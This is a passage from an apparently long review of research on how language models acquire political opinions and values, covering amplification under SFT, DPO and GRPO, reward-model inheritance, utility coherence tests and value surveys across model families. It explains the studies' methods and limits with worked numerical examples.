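Amplification on covered questions was smaller when measured with this score, especially after SFT alone, but it didn't disappear. It also appeared when the researchers tested the models on examples from the training data. They concluded that neither the use of top answers nor generalisation to new wording had caused it.

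The second score shows that the model's whole distribution moves strongly toward one group, but it is still a poor test of frequency matching. It compares the model with the groups' real survey answers, which are often similar, while the training data contains only each group's majority answer. Suppose that 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans answer yes to a question. In the training data, every Democratic example is a yes and every Republican example a no. A model trained on 70 percent Democratic examples that gives yes exactly 70 percent is 10 points from the Democrats and 30 from the Republicans, who are 20 points apart. Its agreement is

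0.5 + (30 − 10) / (2 × 20) = 1,

so it again appears to amplify by 30 points. Only if the two groups were unanimous on opposite sides would the score be 70 percent.

The models' confidence in their answers is more informative. Liu and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 (every option equally probable) to 1 (complete certainty). A model that split its probability equally between the two groups' answers would score 0 on a question with two options and 0.5 on one with four. After SFT on balanced data, average confidence was below 0.25, so SFT may have come fairly close to matching the data. After the three sequences that included DPO, confidence ranged from about 0.7 to over 0.9. Those models were often nearly certain of one answer, although the data as a whole favoured neither group.

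Training with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO produced both the lowest amplification score and the highest confidence on balanced data. A low amplification score therefore doesn't mean that a model gives each view its proper share on every question. It may give one group's answer with near certainty on some questions and the other group's on the rest.

### What each method rewards

The training objectives help explain these differences. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so if a view appears in 70 percent of the examples, the loss is lowest when the model gives that view a probability of 70 percent, whatever probability it gave before.

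DPO has a different ideal. If an answer is the chosen one in a share p of the comparisons, the loss is lowest when

log(new odds / starting odds) = (1/β) log[p / (1 − p)],

where the odds compare that answer with the other one and β controls how far the model may move. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1. With p at 70 percent, the ideal is to multiply the starting odds by nearly 4,800, which would turn an even split into near certainty. Real training stops well short of this, but it pushes in that direction.

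The same formula may explain the high confidence after training on balanced data. If 14 of the 25 versions of one question happened to favour one answer and 11 the other, the ideal odds would go from even to about 11 to 1. Small chance imbalances in the data could therefore produce confident answers, some on each side.

GRPO doesn't reward a model most for matching the target proportions either. When the target is the Democratic answer 70 percent of the time, a model that always gives that answer matches the target 70 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent (0.7² + 0.3²) for a model that gives it 70 percent of the time. In practice, GRPO amplified less than DPO did. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO learns from differences among the eight sampled answers and has little to learn from when most of them agree.

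Pretraining and SFT can reasonably be expected to make a model express views about as often as they appear in its training data, but training on preferences or rewards cannot. Even if the post-training data contained a perfectly representative sample of opinion, the assistant could end up giving the majority view nearly every time.

The formulas also fit the results of Liu and colleagues' attempts to remove an existing political preference. A second round of SFT restored equal agreement with Democrats and Republicans when its data was close to balanced, however strong the original preference. DPO on balanced data left the preference largely in place, as the formula predicts, because log(0.5/0.5) is zero. With DPO, strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. After SFT, DPO and GRPO in that order, some models, including 4 of the 11 Llama models and 8 of the 11 Olmo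 models, never reached equal agreement, whatever data mixture the last stage used. Two models trained on the same final data can therefore have different political preferences because their earlier training differed.

### Reasoning before answering

Liu and colleagues also trained models to write out their reasoning before choosing an option. For SFT and DPO, another language model wrote a short argument for each target answer, while for GRPO the models produced their own reasoning.

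With reasoning, agreement roughly equaled the training share, so a model trained on 70 percent Democratic examples gave the Democratic answer on about 70 percent of the covered questions. On uncovered questions, the training share had less influence than it did without reasoning. But the models' confidence was close to 1 for every mixture, because their reasoning had already determined the answer before they gave it.

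The proportions are right across the set of questions, but each question gets a firm answer. The researchers used greedy decoding for the reasoning, so they saw only one line of reasoning per question. They would need to sample many for the same question to find out whether 70 percent reach the Democratic answer.

### Opinions from data that contains none

Developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, a practice called distillation. Liu and colleagues selected pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers.

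The smaller models picked up the leanings. In every comparison, the smaller model trained on the first model's answers agreed more with the first model's favoured group than the one trained on the second model's answers did. The effect appeared even with mathematics problems, whose solutions the models wrote out in full, so numbered options can't fully explain it. The effect varied in size with the training sequence and was smallest in the Qwen student.

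This training data contained no opinions to count, yet it changed the models' opinions. This is a problem for any simple version of the frequency hypothesis. The same effect could occur in pretraining, since developers now include a good deal of text written by other models. The experiment used two deliberately slanted teachers and concentrated fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in an ordinary corpus.

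### What reward models inherit

For methods such as PPO, developers often train a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They usually adapt an existing language model to make it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

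Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". But in both families, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

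To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, it mostly disappeared. Models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000, and a pair of reward models from another team still differed from each other after more than 630,000. That team used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

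Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models starting from post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma. The gap could have arisen in the developers' earlier post-training, so they also checked the base models. Base Llama already ranked agency words higher than base Gemma did, and communion words lower.

A leaning of this kind can affect an assistant twice. In the standard theory of reward-based training, which the paper sets out, the trained model's probability for an answer y is proportional to

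p_base(y | x) · exp[β r(x, y)],

where r is the reward and β here sets the strength of its influence. Suppose a base model gives 60 percent to one of two answers, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the share stays at 60 percent. If the reward model has inherited the same leaning and favours the first answer by another factor of 1.5, the odds become 2.25 to 1 and the share rises to 69 percent.

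This is good evidence that differences from pretraining can persist through later training, but weak evidence that word or opinion frequencies caused those differences. The Llama and Gemma base models differ in size and design as well as in their data, and nobody outside the companies can count how often praise for freedom or love appears in each corpus. One-word answers also leave out the reasons and qualifications that make up most real opinions.

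### Moral concepts before and after post-training

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared the internal activity of seven base models with that of their post-trained versions. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity over short scenarios that involved it and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern lay further along this direction than other posts did.

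All seven base models distinguished all five concerns, so pretraining alone is enough for a network to learn to do this. The separation was modest in some cases. The researchers report only that every result exceeded 0.55, on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

Post-training changed how clearly the models distinguished five moral concerns, but the changes varied by model. Care stood out more in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and sanctity in Mistral's model, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separated all five concerns less clearly. When the researchers increased activity along the direction for one concern, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire usually shifted toward that concern. After post-training, this intervention had less effect on the Qwen models and more effect on the smaller Llama and Mistral models.

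Recognising a moral concern is different from endorsing it. A network would need a concept of sanctity to predict religious writing, whether believers wrote 20 or 80 percent of the corpus. The study therefore supports persona selection's claim that post-training reuses existing concepts, but it contains no evidence about whether a model's opinions follow how often those opinions appear in its pretraining data.

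### Working back from an assistant to its corpus

Researchers usually can't tell from an assistant's answers how common a view was in pretraining. Suppose an assistant supports a policy in 80 percent of its answers, which is odds of 4 to 1. Its base model may also have supported the policy 80 percent of the time, if post-training had no effect. But the base model may have supported it 60 percent of the time, if post-training multiplied the odds by 2.7, or 40 percent of the time, if post-training multiplied them by 6 and reversed the majority. Post-trained models also give less varied survey answers, which makes the problem worse. If an assistant gives the same answer 99 times in 100, it is hard to tell whether its base model gave that answer 55 percent of the time or 90 percent.

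Agreement among assistants from different companies also doesn't show whether their leanings come from pretraining. Their pretraining corpora overlap, but their post-training data may overlap too. In some of the datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined, the post-training data leaned even further left than the pretraining data. Some developers also train on other assistants' answers, as the WildChat data shows, so their models can pick up those assistants' leanings.

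Researchers might try to avoid the effects of post-training by giving an assistant a plain document to continue instead of a question. Marks and colleagues find that the continuations usually look much like a base model's. But the coin-flip experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect such text too, so this method is at best a rough substitute for testing the base model.

Comparing assistants can reveal more about the effects of pretraining than studying one alone. If two base models differ only in a known part of their corpus and then receive the same post-training, any remaining difference larger than the usual variation between runs must come from pretraining. Tice and colleagues used this design, but even in their experiment, post-training changed how some of the models ranked against each other, so the gap between two assistants was a poor measure of the gap between their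 base models.

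## Whether models have coherent values that a mirror of the corpus could not produce

The people whose writing makes up a corpus disagree with one another, so a tally of their views need not be as coherent as one person's views. Yet some models' preferences are coherent across hundreds of choices, and more so in larger models. On one reading, these models have values of their own, which even an accurate count of opinions in the corpus would not capture.

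### Fitting one scale to hundreds of choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They gave each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They typically asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and used both orders of the options.

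A model that picked "A" whichever order the two options came in was counted as indifferent between them. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. But in either order, it took the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, so it seems to have defaulted to "A" when it had no strong preference. The base models in earlier studies, by contrast, picked the first option on almost every question.

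The researchers then looked for a single scale that could explain all of a model's choices. They used a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x a utility that varies from one choice to the next around an average μₓ with variance σₓ². The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should prefer the first to the second 84 percent of the time, the second to the third 84 percent, and the first to the third 98 percent. The scale thus predicts comparisons that were not used to fit it. In larger models these predictions were more accurate.

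Mazeika and colleagues also measured how often preferences form a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The rate fell steeply as models scored higher on a standard test of knowledge, and was below 1 percent for the largest.

Some of the fitted preferences look unlike any view one would find by counting stated opinions. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Few people can have argued for that rate in writing. The figure comes from fitting a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is the exponential of (the difference in b divided by a). When a model's choices depend little on the number of lives,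 a is small, so even a mild preference between countries produces an extreme rate. Such a preference could also come from related text about the two countries that never compares the value of lives.

Mazeika and colleagues list only post-trained models for most of their experiments, so the results describe assistants. They also found that larger models' utilities were more similar to one another, and suggested overlapping pretraining data as the likely reason. Overlapping post-training data could have the same effect.

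### Majorities that form a cycle

Coherent preferences are evidence that a model doesn't match the overall frequency of views in its corpus, but only on certain questions. Suppose three equally large groups of writers rank outcomes A, B and C differently.

| Authors' ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |
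| Majority | A (67%) | B (67%) | C (67%) |

Each author's preferences are consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that always gave the corpus's most common answer would have the same cycle. A model that instead matched the frequency of each answer, as though a new author answered each question, would give three answers that form a cycle a third of the time (8/27 + 1/27), more often than if it answered by coin flip. No Thurstonian scale fits these majorities, because A's average utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

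A model that kept to one persona would never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever group the persona came from. Coherent preferences are therefore compatible with the simulator view. They are evidence against overall frequency matching only where the majority preferences in the corpus conflict.

On many of the 500 outcomes, a model that copied the majority view in its corpus would probably look just as coherent as one with values of its own. For example, nearly everyone who writes about such things would prefer a fall in poverty to a kayak, and a kayak to an asteroid impact. A sharper test would be to find triples of outcomes on which the majorities in a corpus form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then check whether a base model trained on that corpus shows the same cycle.

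The number of cycles researchers find also depends on how they count them. Suppose 70 percent of authors rank the outcomes A, B, C and the other 30 percent rank them C, B, A. If researchers use a frequency-matching model's most common answer to each question, they would find no cycles, because the majority answers are consistent. If they use single sampled answers, they would find cycles 21 percent of the time. To bring that below 1 percent, the model would have to give the same answer to each question about 99 percent of the time. On questions that divide the authors, this would be extreme amplification, but preference training alone can produce it.

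Each comparison was a separate prompt, so the model had no cue in the text to keep the same character across questions. The persona selection model can explain an assistant's coherence across these prompts, because post-training has already put most of the probability on one character. A base model has no such default character, so its coherence would be harder to explain.

*Utility Engineering* contains some evidence that preferences belong to personas. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each one separately. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. A model that mirrored how often each speaker expresses a view would also show these differences. The default assistant's preferences may be coherent in the same way as the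 simulated Sanders's.

### When a better outcome loses

A scale that fits a fixed list of choices may still fail to fit new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by taking outcomes from the same list and writing a "ladder" of seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder about a recession, for instance, might run from a severe one to a barely noticeable one. They began with 146 ladders and kept the 100 on which the judgments of another language model, GPT-5.5, reliably matched the intended order.

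They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question 20 times at temperature 0, with the two outcomes in reverse order half the time. If a model prefers the middling recession to some other outcome, it should also prefer the milder recession to that outcome. The seven versions' win rates against each outcome should therefore never fall as the versions improve. Even a drop from 50 to 48 percent counts as a failure. Each model produced 3,000 sets of seven win rates, and the table shows the percentage of sets without a drop for some of the models.

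| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | |

Even the best model failed on a fifth of its curves. Capability did not predict the results well. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B did better than both when none of them reasoned. Letting models reason before answering helped in five of the six pairs, most in GPT-5.4 Nano, but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse.

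These findings conflict less with the low cycle rates than they appear to. A curve has six steps and fails if it drops at any one of them. The average score over all configurations was 59.5 percent, which is what a model would get if each step independently had about a 92 percent chance of being in order. Neighbouring versions are also much more alike than most pairs drawn from 500 assorted outcomes, so small inconsistencies are more likely to show.

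A model can also score well on this measure without responding to the improvements along the ladder. For example, a model that rejects all seven versions every time has a flat curve, which passes. Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat, and with reasoning it had both the highest score and the smallest share of curves with a statistically detectable upward trend (58 percent). Some of its apparent coherence may come from curves on which the improvements made no difference. A flat curve can be reasonable if the other outcome is far better or far worse than every version.

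The 10.1 percent score for GLM-4.5, the only base model in the study, is hard to interpret. Ajayi and colleagues took its preferences from probabilities rather than written answers, and if those probabilities vary continuously, even a tiny dip makes an otherwise passing curve fail. According to an appendix, the base model's trend was strong but in the wrong direction. Yet 87.4 percent of its curves were significant in what the appendix describes as a test for an upward trend. Until someone resolves this conflict, the score is poor evidence about the coherence of base models.

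Ajayi and colleagues suggest that incoherent models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data. They point out that scores were lower for religion and personal freedom than for life and species, where they expect less disagreement. The comparison uses only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

Disagreement among authors would not by itself explain the drops. Suppose 60 percent of authors prefer the middle version of an outcome to some alternative. If all authors agree that the next version is better, the same 60 percent will prefer that one to the alternative, and others may too. The share can't fall, so a model that matched overall frequency exactly would pass. It could fail if authors disagreed about which version was better, but the models ranked the versions in the intended order in about 97 percent of direct comparisons.

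Conditional frequency can produce a drop even when everyone agrees on the order, because different wording may draw on a different set of authors. For example, authors in two kinds of source might all prefer version 6 to version 5.

| | Source X prefers it to the alternative | Source Y prefers it to the alternative | Weight on X | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | 90% | 30% | 0.7 | 72% |
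| Version 6 | 95% | 40% | 0.4 | 62% |

Support rises within each source, but the model's support falls at version 6 because its wording is less typical of source X. A researcher could test for this by rewording each version several times. If the drops appeared at different versions when the wording changed, they would reflect which texts the prompt resembled rather than a settled view of the outcome.

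Training a model on separate preferences doesn't seem to make its values coherent either. *Geometry of Values* (2026) trained models on pairs of values, such as justice over autonomy, and then combined the resulting weight changes. A model that learns to rank one value above a second, and the second above a third, should also rank the first above the third. The researchers could reverse individual preferences, but the combined models gave nearly random answers on this test. The weight changes from different pairs were close to orthogonal, meaning they altered the network in unrelated directions.

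### Coherent moral judgments from base models

Base models need a different approach, since they answer direct questions so poorly. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which needs no human labels. They gave four base models statements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" and had the algorithm search for the most coherent way to mark them all true or false. It looks for labels yᵢ for the statements xᵢ that give a high value to

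Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements),

with a penalty for contradictions. The algorithm starts from a few random labels, then repeatedly proposes a new or changed label. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck too early.

On 2,024 everyday moral judgments, the labels matched those of crowd workers at least 81 percent of the time for all four models. When asked directly, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance. Agreement for Mistral 7B rose from 67 to 96 percent on another set of everyday moral questions, but only from 49 to 60 percent on questions about which of two situations was more pleasant. Base models have therefore learned much more about common moral judgments than their direct answers show.

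The method could be revealing a value the model already had or selecting a persona. The formula favours the second interpretation, because the model predicts each label with the other labels in its prompt, and those labels are evidence about what sort of person is doing the labelling. So a search for labels that predict one another is in effect a search for a recognisable labeller with consistent opinions.

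That labeller need not hold the most common views. In a hypothetical corpus, 70 percent of moral judgments come from ordinary writers, who give the usual answer 80 percent of the time, and 30 percent come from members of a strict sect, who give the sect's answer 99 percent of the time. Once there are enough labels to identify the source, the usual answers score an average of log 0.8, or −0.22, per statement, and the sect's answers score log 0.99, or −0.01. The algorithm would choose the sect's labels, although most of the judgments in the corpus contradict them.

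In the experiment, the search mostly arrived at mainstream judgments, but the test made that likely. The people who built one of its two main datasets had discarded ambiguous items and required, for example, four out of five annotators to agree. All the annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada or Britain. High accuracy shows that the model can find a consensus where there is one, but not how it would divide its answers where people disagree.

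Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives models latent moral reasoning. Their results support this if the term means the ability to recognise what people would judge wrong. To test whether a model favours one set of values, a researcher could run the search on contested questions, starting from labels written in the voice of different groups. If every search ended with the same answers, the model would have a leaning independent of the starting persona. If a socialist's and a libertarian's labels led to two different consistent sets of answers, the starting labels would be determining which character the model expressed. Even the study's direct questions involved some choice of character, because the prompt encouraged the base models to behave like assistants.

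### Family, size and post-training in 106 models

If coherent values emerged from scale alone, models of similar size should have similar values regardless of who made them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models using 242 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each question in 625 described situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk and the speaker's place in a hierarchy. They then converted the answers into scores on ten values from a psychological theory, including power, tradition and benevolence.

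For each of 22 representative models, they report the distance between the model's average scores and the average for people around the world. The table gives the range of these distances for each family with more than one model among the 22.

| Family | Models | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan | 2 | 0.41 to 0.51 |
| Claude | 2 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Llama | 2 | 0.68 to 0.89 |
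| Qwen | 5 | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| GPT | 6 | 0.95 to 1.14 |

Models from the same developer tend to be about equally far from the human average, and only the Llama and Qwen ranges overlap. Distance has no clear relationship to model size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it is 0.70 with 3 billion parameters, 0.91 with 7 billion and 0.77 with 14 billion. Models in a family share much of their pretraining data but also their developer's post-training methods, so the table can't separate the effects of the two. Two models equally far from the average may also hold opposite values, because distance doesn't measure direction.

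The effect of post-training varies even within a model family. An appendix to the paper gives the distance of base models and their post-trained versions from the human average on a two-dimensional map of the ten values. Post-training brought the model closer to that average in 11 of 24 pairs from the Qwen and Llama families and moved it farther away in the other 13. The individual distances are rough because such maps distort them, but they don't support the paper's statement that post-training moves Qwen models almost directly toward human values.

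To separate the influences, Zhang and colleagues use a regression to predict each value score from a model's family, the logarithm of its size and whether it has been post-trained. The regression has one post-training coefficient for all families. If post-training raised a score by 0.2 in one family and lowered it by 0.2 in another, that coefficient could come out near zero despite two large effects. Using a separate coefficient for each family would avoid this.

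The study also found that later models' answers clustered more tightly, and interprets the clusters as a stable core of values that forms as models compress their data. But the series from GPT-2 to GPT-5 begins with base models and ends with post-trained ones, so it can't show that scale caused the tightening. In the study's direct comparisons within three generations of models, post-training alone narrowed the spread of answers. Base models also often choose survey answers by where they appear in the list, which could make their scores look scattered for reasons unrelated to values.
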